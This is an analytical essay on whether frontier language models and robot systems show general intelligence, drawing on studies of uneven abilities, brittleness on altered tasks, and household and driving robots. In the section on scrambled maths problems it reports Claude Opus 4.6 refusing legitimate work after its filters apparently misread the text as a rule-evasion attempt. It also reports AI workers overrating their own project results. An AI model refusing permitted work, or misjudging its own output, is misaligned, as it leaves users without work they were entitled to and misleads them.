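Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Even with these exclusions, he judged Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI, and called it Jagged AGI.

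In one of his tests, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and detect the controls, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

A humanities project went less smoothly. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously demanding literature course at the University of Michigan, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable for a fun, engaging version. Its first attempt was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. After he complained, it made a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems with great confidence, without considering what Auden had written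 about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

The finished site impressed him, and he thought it would have taken people months to build. He was not sure whether the early versions showed a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own poor description of what he wanted. He had asked for fun, though, so the model had at least some of the information it needed.

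### From gaps to special abilities

Sceptics can argue that someone who can solve a hard problem in a subject can usually solve the easy ones too, because the same understanding helps with both. On this view, a model that solves the hard problem but fails an easy one must be getting its answer another way, such as through a skill that fits only problems of that kind. A model with enough of these failures starts to look like a collection of special abilities with gaps between them.

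But "easy" here means easy for people, who would look just as uneven if we judged them by what is easy for a calculator. Human gaps also attract less attention because people designed most jobs around what people can do, so employers don't, for example, ask for mental arithmetic with ten-digit numbers.

Chollet and LeCun would accept this comparison, but if any large gap in ability rules out generality, the word "general" no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from AlphaGo Zero. A useful standard has to allow some gaps, as the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues does.

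The gaps also change over time. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, leading models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch's basic chart and the rise from 6 to 38 freelance projects are further examples. But progress is not always even. In tests of long office tasks by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse presentation.

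Gaps in ability that shift over time are evidence against fixed limits in the models, but they are compatible with a collection of specialized abilities. A company could close each gap by training for it. If gaps closed in work that nobody had trained the model to do, that would be stronger evidence of general intelligence, but companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check.

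A third possibility is that many failures have a single cause. The clearest case is the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the harness kept its private reasoning. Losing its earlier reasoning had hurt Astra's performance across dozens of games, but someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that it lacked the particular skills each game required.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI in general. It attributes uneven ability to a few brain functions that are hard to learn from people's behaviour alone, including lifelong learning, flexibility, common sense and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). It proposes training models on brain data to supply these functions. The list is open to question because it also includes social reasoning, which *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*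 ranks among the models' strengths, although written tests may overstate that ability.

Metacognition is a more promising candidate. Astra didn't notice the flaw in its pilot experiment, and Fable 5.2 didn't notice that its Auden course was dull. The Center for AI Safety found that AI workers tend to be too optimistic about their freelance projects, and that results improved when a separate AI critic checked each project against the client's instructions. These failures in research, teaching and design are of the same kind, so a shared weakness explains them better than three missing skills would.

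Missing context is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1's cluttered chart. A model on its first day hasn't had the months an employee has to learn which charts their editor likes, but Fable 5.1 had many good charts to imitate.

### Work needs its weakest part

The sceptics' best reply is that real work fails if any essential part of it fails. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a model has a 99% chance of doing each of the first nine correctly but only a 20% chance on the tenth. Its average is 91%, but if the steps are independent, it will complete the project only 18% of the time. A system with a 91% chance on every step would have the same average but complete the project 39% of the time.

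This could explain why models with excellent benchmark scores complete so few freelance projects. It also suggests that average scores overstate the models' breadth. A commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues cites a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score on a ten-part test of mental abilities from 57% to about 24%.

The reply is convincing about automation. A company can't replace its designer with a model that meets 65% of the requirements for a chart. It is less convincing about general intelligence, because people also depend on others for the parts of a project they can't do. Mollick thought that with a few hours of his own work a week, he could make a real attempt at a business Fable had planned. A model that needs such help is less independent than the forecasts of AGI suggest, but a narrow program would need far more.

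The leading models can usefully help with part of the work on an enormous range of projects. In mid-2026, they could finish far fewer to a standard that a client would accept without changes, although they still managed this for 38 of the 240 projects.

### Which patterns of gaps would matter

The sceptics would have a strong case if a model's gaps were unrelated. We would expect its successes to match the tasks its developers had trained it on. Closing one gap would leave the others unchanged, so better memory would help only with memory tests. Failures after a small change to a familiar task would also be consistent with their view.

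The opposite pattern would be a few weaknesses that recur in many subjects and shrink together. If adding a single critic or form of memory improved the model's research, design and teaching at the same time, it would be hard to argue that the model had a separate ability for each. Improvement in kinds of work that no developer had trained the model for would be even stronger evidence against separate abilities.

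The results from 2026 are closer to this second pattern, but they leave the sceptics a good argument. Epoch found that models' abilities divided by type of task rather than by subject, with better results on defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Defined tasks are also the ones a computer can check, so they are the easiest to reward in training. The models may therefore be good at whatever developers can score automatically and worse at everything else. Researchers could test this by having human judges score a varied set of open-ended tasks over several generations of models, then comparing the rate of improvement with that on automatically checked tasks.

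A system can be very weak at some tasks and still do far more kinds of work than any specialised program, so uneven ability does not save the forecast of *no general machine*. It does support Kelly's stronger prediction that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do, which still held for every model Epoch tested in November.

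## Failures when a familiar task is slightly changed

A system is brittle when it fails at a task only slightly different from ones it solves. A model that writes good code but draws bad charts is uneven rather than brittle, because coding and charting are different tasks. Brittleness casts doubt on benchmark scores in general, since a model that solves a problem but fails a slightly changed version may have succeeded only because it had seen the original before.

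In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) alters the riddle so that he rides out on Monday. This version has no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday, but language models often invent one for altered riddles like this.

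### Common tasks and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted such failures from the models' training. They expected a system trained mainly to predict likely text to do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though the decoding method is the same. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence had a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

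GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as a sentence. It decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time if it was not. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. But a program that counted back 12 letters would decode likely and unlikely messages equally well, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on something else.

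A year later the same researchers tested o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i* into reverse alphabetical order. o1 was also still much more accurate when the answer was more likely text. On ciphers, it decoded 47% of the least likely messages correctly and 92% of the most likely.

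### Alphabets in a new order

If *abcd* becomes *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* should become *ijkm*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem like this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the problems with made-up alphabets. For instance, if *e* and *m* swap places, *abcd* becomes *abcm* and *ijkl* should become *ijke*.

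People still did well on the simple problems, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On complex problems, both people and models did badly with any alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also altered puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits. Moving the gap away from its usual corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, and replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

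Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the failures to difficulty with counting, because a solver has to keep track of each letter's position in the new alphabet. When they gave GPT-4 the ability to run code, it wrote programs to look up the positions without any hint, and did about as well as people.

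This is a good reason not to treat every failure on an altered problem as a failure of reasoning. But counting may not fully explain these failures, because Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked only that.

### Irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. In a further test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

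| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models, and the drop among weaker ones was less consistent than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 models with downloadable weights and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The rewritten problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

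The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more, and extra length doesn't explain the drop. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that did affect the answer, o1-preview still scored 94.0%. The model was much worse at ignoring irrelevant clauses than at following a longer problem.

Some of the clauses are ambiguous, though. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to donate some of each. A reader could reasonably think the donation was meant to change the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, who also tend to assume that every number in a school problem matters. In a French experiment from around 1980, most of the young children told how many sheep and goats were on a ship used those numbers to calculate the captain's age.

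The recent evidence on irrelevant clauses comes mainly from small models. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) reports that, on a test in Bangla, models with 3 to 12 billion weights lost up to 41 points, and those specialised in reasoning lost 14 to 20. GPT-6 Astra solves far harder mathematics, so it would be surprising if an irrelevant clause made it fail. But solving hard problems can't prove that a model ignores irrelevant details in easy ones.

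### Longer versions of a known puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on longer versions of familiar puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, but the paper reports that the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

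*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that writing out every move tests output length rather than problem-solving. In a preliminary experiment, several models had to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Programming textbooks often contain this program, so the models may have remembered it, which weakens the evidence.

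The Apple researchers also responded to the point about length that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the models ran out of space. But occasional slips could produce this result even in a system that had the right procedure. With a 2% chance of error per move, the first error would come at about move 50 on average, and the chance of completing all 255 moves would be below 1%. Many people would also slip if they had to write out hundreds of moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, but weaker evidence that they did not understand them.

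Another puzzle had a plainer fault. Pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who could be together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions had no solution. For example, six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, so a model's failure to get them across is not evidence of a weakness.

### Scrambled problems and altered riddles

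Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. They disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. In some versions they reversed the words or wrote the text back and forth across a grid, and in another they put "not not" before numbers and adjectives. They explained each disguise to the model unless it was obvious.

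GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. Several smaller models with downloadable weights lost around half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to work on the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attempt to get around its rules.

Even the strong models had odd weaknesses. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The competition problems were also public, so a model that unscrambled one might have remembered the answer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that leading models can handle strange formatting than evidence that they can reason without relying on memory.

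The altered riddles are harder to dismiss. Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 pairs like the one about the cowboy and gave them to nine models and 100 people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

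In about nine tenths of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick where none existed. To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

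People mostly gave the plain answer to the same questions, even though a question ending in "How is this possible?" normally has a trick, so that wording is a weak defence of the models. A better defence is that the models answered without extended reasoning, whereas GPT-5.4 used a very high reasoning setting when it did so well on scrambled mathematics. Rerunning the riddles with reasoning turned on would show whether the same models can catch the mistake.

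Other tests of altered puzzles can exaggerate the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes famous puzzles that people edited to make them trivial. They were told to check that large models still got the edited puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. Puzzles chosen this way show that such failures exist, but the failure rate on them doesn't measure how common the failures are.

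### The sceptics' argument

These experiments support an argument against general intelligence in language models:

1. A general ability would survive small changes to a task.
2. Language models' success does not survive small changes.
3. So their success rests on stored patterns rather than a general ability.

Human reasoning doesn't meet the standard in the first premise. In a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but typically only about one person in ten gets it right. If the cards instead show four people's drinks or ages, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, even though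 the logic is the same.

Psychologists call this a content effect. GPT-4's trouble with the rarer cipher is similar, because in both cases a familiar version is much easier than an unfamiliar one with the same structure. If such brittleness proved that models lack general intelligence, it would prove the same about people.

It is more reasonable to assume that a general ability should survive changes that people cope with easily. On that assumption, the made-up alphabets and altered riddles are evidence against general ability in the models that failed on them. But people did poorly on the original riddles. They relied too much on literal answers, while the models relied too much on tricks. Across the original and altered riddles together, people got about 66% right and the models 68%.

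The second premise was much closer to the truth in 2023 than it is now. New names and numbers in school arithmetic hardly affect strong models, and rare versions of simple tasks had nearly stopped causing errors by the time of o1. GPT-5.4 can also read most scrambled text. In 2026, models still failed on altered riddles, at least without extended reasoning, and on some unusual ways of writing text. GPT-5 also failed to translate into an invented language written in Hebrew letters with vowel marks. It is less clear whether irrelevant clauses or unlikely answers still cause mistakes in the newest models.

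Failures on altered tasks don't show that models can only repeat stored answers. The memorisation test is good evidence that models sometimes answer a riddle they have stored instead of the altered one they were given. But the nine models solved about half of the altered riddles, and a model that could only repeat stored answers would have solved almost none. Failures can also come from one weak component, as when GPT-4 needed code to keep track of letters. Długosz and colleagues found different likely causes in different models, including poor arithmetic and difficulty with an unfamiliar answer format. A model can use stored patterns and more general methods together, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which failed.

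### Reliability and generality

Brittleness makes a model harder to rely on. A person who can work out an ordinary bill can usually work out one with an unusual discount, so an employer doesn't test every variation. A brittle model's success on common cases is weaker evidence that it will handle rare ones, where mistakes may be most serious.

Brittleness matters less to the forecast of *no general machine*. The model o1-preview still solved 77% of the problems with an irrelevant clause, and GPT-5.4 solved most competition problems in formats it had probably rarely seen. If every small change had reduced the models' scores to zero, their apparent breadth would have been little more than a long list of remembered questions. Brittleness lowers the skill we can credit to models across their range of tasks, but it does not make them specialised machines or make the forecast correct.

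## Robots, games and other skills beyond text

Many human skills are physical, so a model that works only through a screen lacks them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can explain how to fold a towel but cannot fold one. Since 2022, researchers have also trained the kind of network behind language models to play games and control robots. By the autumn of 2026, one company's robots could do three chores in homes they had never entered, but they failed almost half the time.

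### How a movement becomes a token

A language model produces tokens, which can stand for things other than pieces of words. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used this to build Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that captions images, chats, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Text uses tokens 0 to 31,999. For measurements such as the force on a joint, the researchers divided the range into 1,024 steps and numbered the steps from 32,000 up. A force of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 is three quarters of the way along, so it becomes step 768, or token 32,768. Button presses are already whole numbers, and images enter the network as small square patches.

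To play a game, Gato takes in the tokens for the current screen and predicts the tokens for the next action. Software turns the action tokens into a button press, the game produces a new screen, and the cycle repeats. Training uses the same penalty as in a language model, but applies it only to text and actions, so Gato is not trained to predict the next picture.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 writes a robot's actions as ordinary numbers. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with networks that had learned from images and text on the web, and trained them to answer a camera image and an instruction with eight numbers. When the instruction was "I'm hungry", one version wrote a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first number controls whether the task ends, the next three move the robot's hand, the next three rotate it, and the last sets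 the gripper. Each movement has 256 possible steps. If the hand could move up to 5 cm either way at a time, the 136 would move it about a third of a centimetre along the third axis.

### One network for 604 tasks

Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs that had each mastered a single task. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that trained only on Atari did so at 44, so training on a wider range of tasks seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled.

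A network that copies hundreds of specialists could be storing separate programs and switching between them. To test this, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training. They then gave several smaller versions of Gato, each with different earlier training, a limited number of demonstrations of each missing task. Earlier training on all the other data helped most with balancing a pole on a cart and with an assembly task. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, practice on similar mazes was enough. At the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

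The strongest sign of transfer came from the real robot arm. Researchers had trained Gato to stack red blocks on blue ones, then gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new demonstrations. But the two tasks are nearly the same, so we can infer little from this about transfer between, say, conversation and block stacking. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not fully benefit from using one network for all its tasks.

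Later agents benefited more from sharing what they learned across tasks, perhaps because they began with models that already understood text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that moves objects, navigates, plays video games and operates a computer screen. In simulated homes it had never seen, it succeeded at 83% of object-picking tasks, more than a specialised program that trained with direct access to the simulator's data. Google DeepMind took a similar approach in 2025 with SIMA 2, which uses a Gemini model to play 3D video games, and Gemini Robotics, which uses one to control robots.

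### What robots learn from the web and from one another

RT-2, a language model adapted to control robots, used what it had learned from web text and pictures to choose what to pick up, but its ways of moving came entirely from robot data. In about 6,000 trials, it did no better than its predecessor, RT-1, on tasks both had practised, but it succeeded about twice as often with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could put a strawberry in the bowl with similar fruit, or choose a rock as an improvised hammer, although neither task was in its robot demonstrations.

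*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robots could also learn from one another. The researchers pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained two models on data from nine robot arms. RT-1-X uses the small network of RT-1, with 35 million weights, and RT-2-X has up to 55 billion. In five laboratories with little data of their own, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50% higher than that of the methods those laboratories had developed. Pooling helped less where plenty of data already existed.

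| Robot and test | RT-1, own data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot, practised skills | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

The small network got worse at all three, probably because it had too few weights to learn from so much varied data. RT-2-X did better than RT-1 at Stanford, but it was also far larger and had been trained on web data, so pooling may not explain the difference.

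A comparison between two models of the same size is more convincing. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in data from another robot, the WidowX arm. RT-2, trained only on data from Google's robot, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X, which also trained on the WidowX data, succeeded 75.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the WidowX data, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so the model had evidently learned skills from one robot's recordings that it could use on another.

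Learning from the web mattered even more. A version of RT-2-X with 5 billion weights succeeded at 48.7% of these tasks when it started from a network trained on the web and 0% when it started from random weights. A network of that size may need more data than robots can supply, but the result still shows that knowledge from images and text can help a machine act. Those domains are much further apart than code and logical formulas. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots absent from the training data, or robots with very different sensors and ways of moving.

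### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence put a robot into homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in these homes, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The company's announcement, also called *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation rather than dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places.

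*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that does more without special preparation. Producing every movement token by token is slow, and the largest RT-2 could produce only one to three actions a second. π0.7 therefore adds a smaller network that takes the main network's activity as input and produces a short stretch of movement all at once.

Its training data include clumsy attempts and failures. A robot that imitated both good and bad attempts would normally learn something in between. Ai and colleagues avoided this by labelling the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from poor attempts, and a user could still ask for a fast attempt of top quality. The prompt can also include a generated picture of how the scene should soon look, which can show details hard to put into words, such as how to grip a fridge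 handle.

With no extra training for these tasks, π0.7 could operate an espresso machine and peel vegetables. It also folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry training, about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried it by remote control. A person could talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, step by step. These look like new combinations of old skills, much like the new rules that language models learn from a prompt. Ai and colleagues write that earlier models of this kind often struggled to follow even instructions from their training unless engineers tuned them for the task.

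The clearest success rates come from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a model called Helix 2.5 on tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The scoring was strict, according to a Chinese account, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. To pass the tidying test, for example, a robot had to put away every one of 13 to 15 toys. An attempt counted as a failure if the task was only almost finished or if a person had to step in for safety.

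爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees this as progress but still well short of dependable housework. The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one took over five minutes to fold four towels. But when a robot failed to grasp the last object in a messy room, it tried again from another angle without help.

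Only the homes and objects were new in this test. Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores in other places, so the result does not show that a robot can work out an unfamiliar chore. It also provides little evidence about language models, because Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Index, a collection of recorded human behaviour. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had started from a network that already handled images and language.

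### Paid work and driving

Robots with some general training have begun to do paid work, mostly in a few repetitive jobs. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes the company's R-noid, a wheeled robot that packs orders and loads boxes. By June, Robot.com had placed nearly 40 of them with about a dozen customers, according to *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (智东西, 2026). One loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York. Robot.com sells R-noid as a practical commercial machine, not a general-purpose assistant.

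Even companies that buy a general robot model usually have to specialise it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers train a version for their own application by uploading data from their robots. By contrast, a language model needs only a new prompt for most new jobs. Physical Intelligence has admitted that real-world robotic applications "are not easy" (quoted in Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

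Driving is the physical skill at which machines have become most reliable. The AGI Society lists Waymo's safety research among the established tests of AI outside text. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million miles, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

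Waymo's driverless cars still make mistakes that few people would. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, so the crash statistics don't include these errors. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

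Waymo's record shows that a machine can be safer than people at a difficult physical task. But its system only drives, which makes it a specialist like the machines Kelly forecast. At the end of 2026, robots could drive in cities more safely than people, pack and load in some workplaces, and finish three household chores a little more than half the time. No robot had shown that it could take over a household's chores or learn a new manual trade as an apprentice does. π0.7 can operate an espresso machine, but that is only one part of Wozniak's coffee test.

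### Why physical skill lags behind

The simplest explanation is a shortage of data. People have filled the web with text and pictures, but almost nobody records the forces in their fingers as they button a shirt. RT-2's robot data was collected by 13 robots over 17 months. If each of the million recordings in Open X-Embodiment lasted 20 seconds, they would add up to about 5,600 hours, fewer than a child spends awake in its first two years.

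Figure's experiment supports this explanation. A version of Helix 2.5 without the Index recordings succeeded in only 9% of attempts, despite having the same design and the same training on the three chores. Success also rose predictably as Figure added recordings. Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, a rate that adds 5,600 hours of recordings in less than three hours. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots had already learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Human recordings can evidently make up for some of the missing robot data.

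Another possible cause is hardware, since robot hands are clumsier than ours and have less sense of touch. If a person operating the same robot by remote control can do the task, the hands are good enough and the fault lies in the software. π0.7 folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts, so better software might not have helped much there without practice on that robot. Hardware can't explain the gap between 9% and 56%, because Figure used the same robots for both. Hardware may matter more for delicate work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes adding cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and feeding their data into one network that controls the legs, arms and fingers.

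Physical work also requires more reliability, because a user can delete a bad paragraph and ask for another but can't undo damage such as a broken vase. A robot that succeeds at each chore 56% of the time would get through three in a row only 18% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. To have a 95% chance of making the bed every day for a month, it would need to succeed 99.8% of the time. The need for reliability explains why few people buy household robots, but not why the robots fail so often.

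In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently. His observation has held up well for movement but less well for sight, which is also ancient but which general-purpose models have become good at. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), which trains one network on language, movement and images, scores an average of 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. The web has billions of pictures and hardly any records of touch or force, so the amount of data seems to predict progress better than the age of the skill.

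### LeCun's argument from robots

LeCun thinks more data will not be enough because the method itself is wrong. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames for this. Even for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its three colours, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits.

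LeCun would instead train a network to discard unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree, and predict only the rest. With such a "world model", a machine could predict the results of different actions and choose the best one before moving. He argues that today's language models need training for every kind of situation they might meet, and that this training will always miss some unusual ones.

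The problem with video doesn't apply directly to most of these robots. Gato and RT-2 predict actions, which are just a few numbers at a time. π0.7 generates pictures of the near future, but it needs only one plausible picture, not a probability for every possible one. LeCun's point about unusual situations is harder to answer, and Waymo's trouble with a freeway closure illustrates it. But if the method were close to its limit, we would expect success to level off as data increased. Figure has not seen that yet, though its trend could still flatten well below the reliability people want.

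In July 2026 LeCun also argued that the "G" in AGI is nonsense because no robot is as capable as a ten-year-old or a cat. He is right about the robots. A ten-year-old can clear the table in a stranger's house when asked, and a cat can cross a cluttered shelf, while the robots in Figure's trial had trouble with towels. But Astra can do things a cat can't, such as read a contract, so each is better at something, like systems A and B in the earlier table. The comparison therefore shows that Astra lacks important skills, not that it is a specialist.

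The ten-year-old is a fairer standard, because most definitions of AGI refer to people. If the definition includes physical tasks, no machine in 2026 meets it. The "G" would still have a meaning, since a robot that matched a ten-year-old would count as a step towards AGI. LeCun denies that even people are general, so better robots would not change his objection to the word. But he did tell Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

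### A mind that cannot move

People with severe paralysis show that someone can be generally intelligent without physical skill. Chen and colleagues cited Stephen Hawking, but he could move normally until adulthood, so a critic could say that his mind had developed by handling things. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a better example because cerebral palsy left him, from birth, with control of little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, and his autobiographical book *Under the Eye of the Clock* won the Whitbread Book of the Year award.

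Nolan could still see, hear and feel, and other people took him from place to place, so his case does not show that a mind could develop without any senses. A language model can take in images, but it has never felt an object's weight or heat. Whether it misses anything essential as a result is an open question, though its scores on understanding physical scenes suggest that it has learned a good deal about the physical world secondhand.

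A language model's limitation also differs from paralysis because the model lacks the skill to control a body as well as the body itself. People with paralysis have learned to control robot arms through brain implants, so what they lacked was a connection to a working limb. A language model connected to a robot arm still needs a large collection of robot recordings before it can do much. This matters little if general intelligence means breadth in mental work, but it matters more if general intelligence means efficiency in learning new skills, because people can learn to use an unfamiliar limb with far less practice.

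The claim *no general machine* fails despite the lag in physical skill, because a system can do an enormous variety of work without a body. But the forecast has held much longer for robots than for software. The robots in paid use in 2026 were mostly specialists or general models that engineers had adapted to one job. No single machine could both do Astra's work and make a bed reliably, so Kelly's stronger prediction, that no one entity will do everything we do better than we do, had not been refuted.
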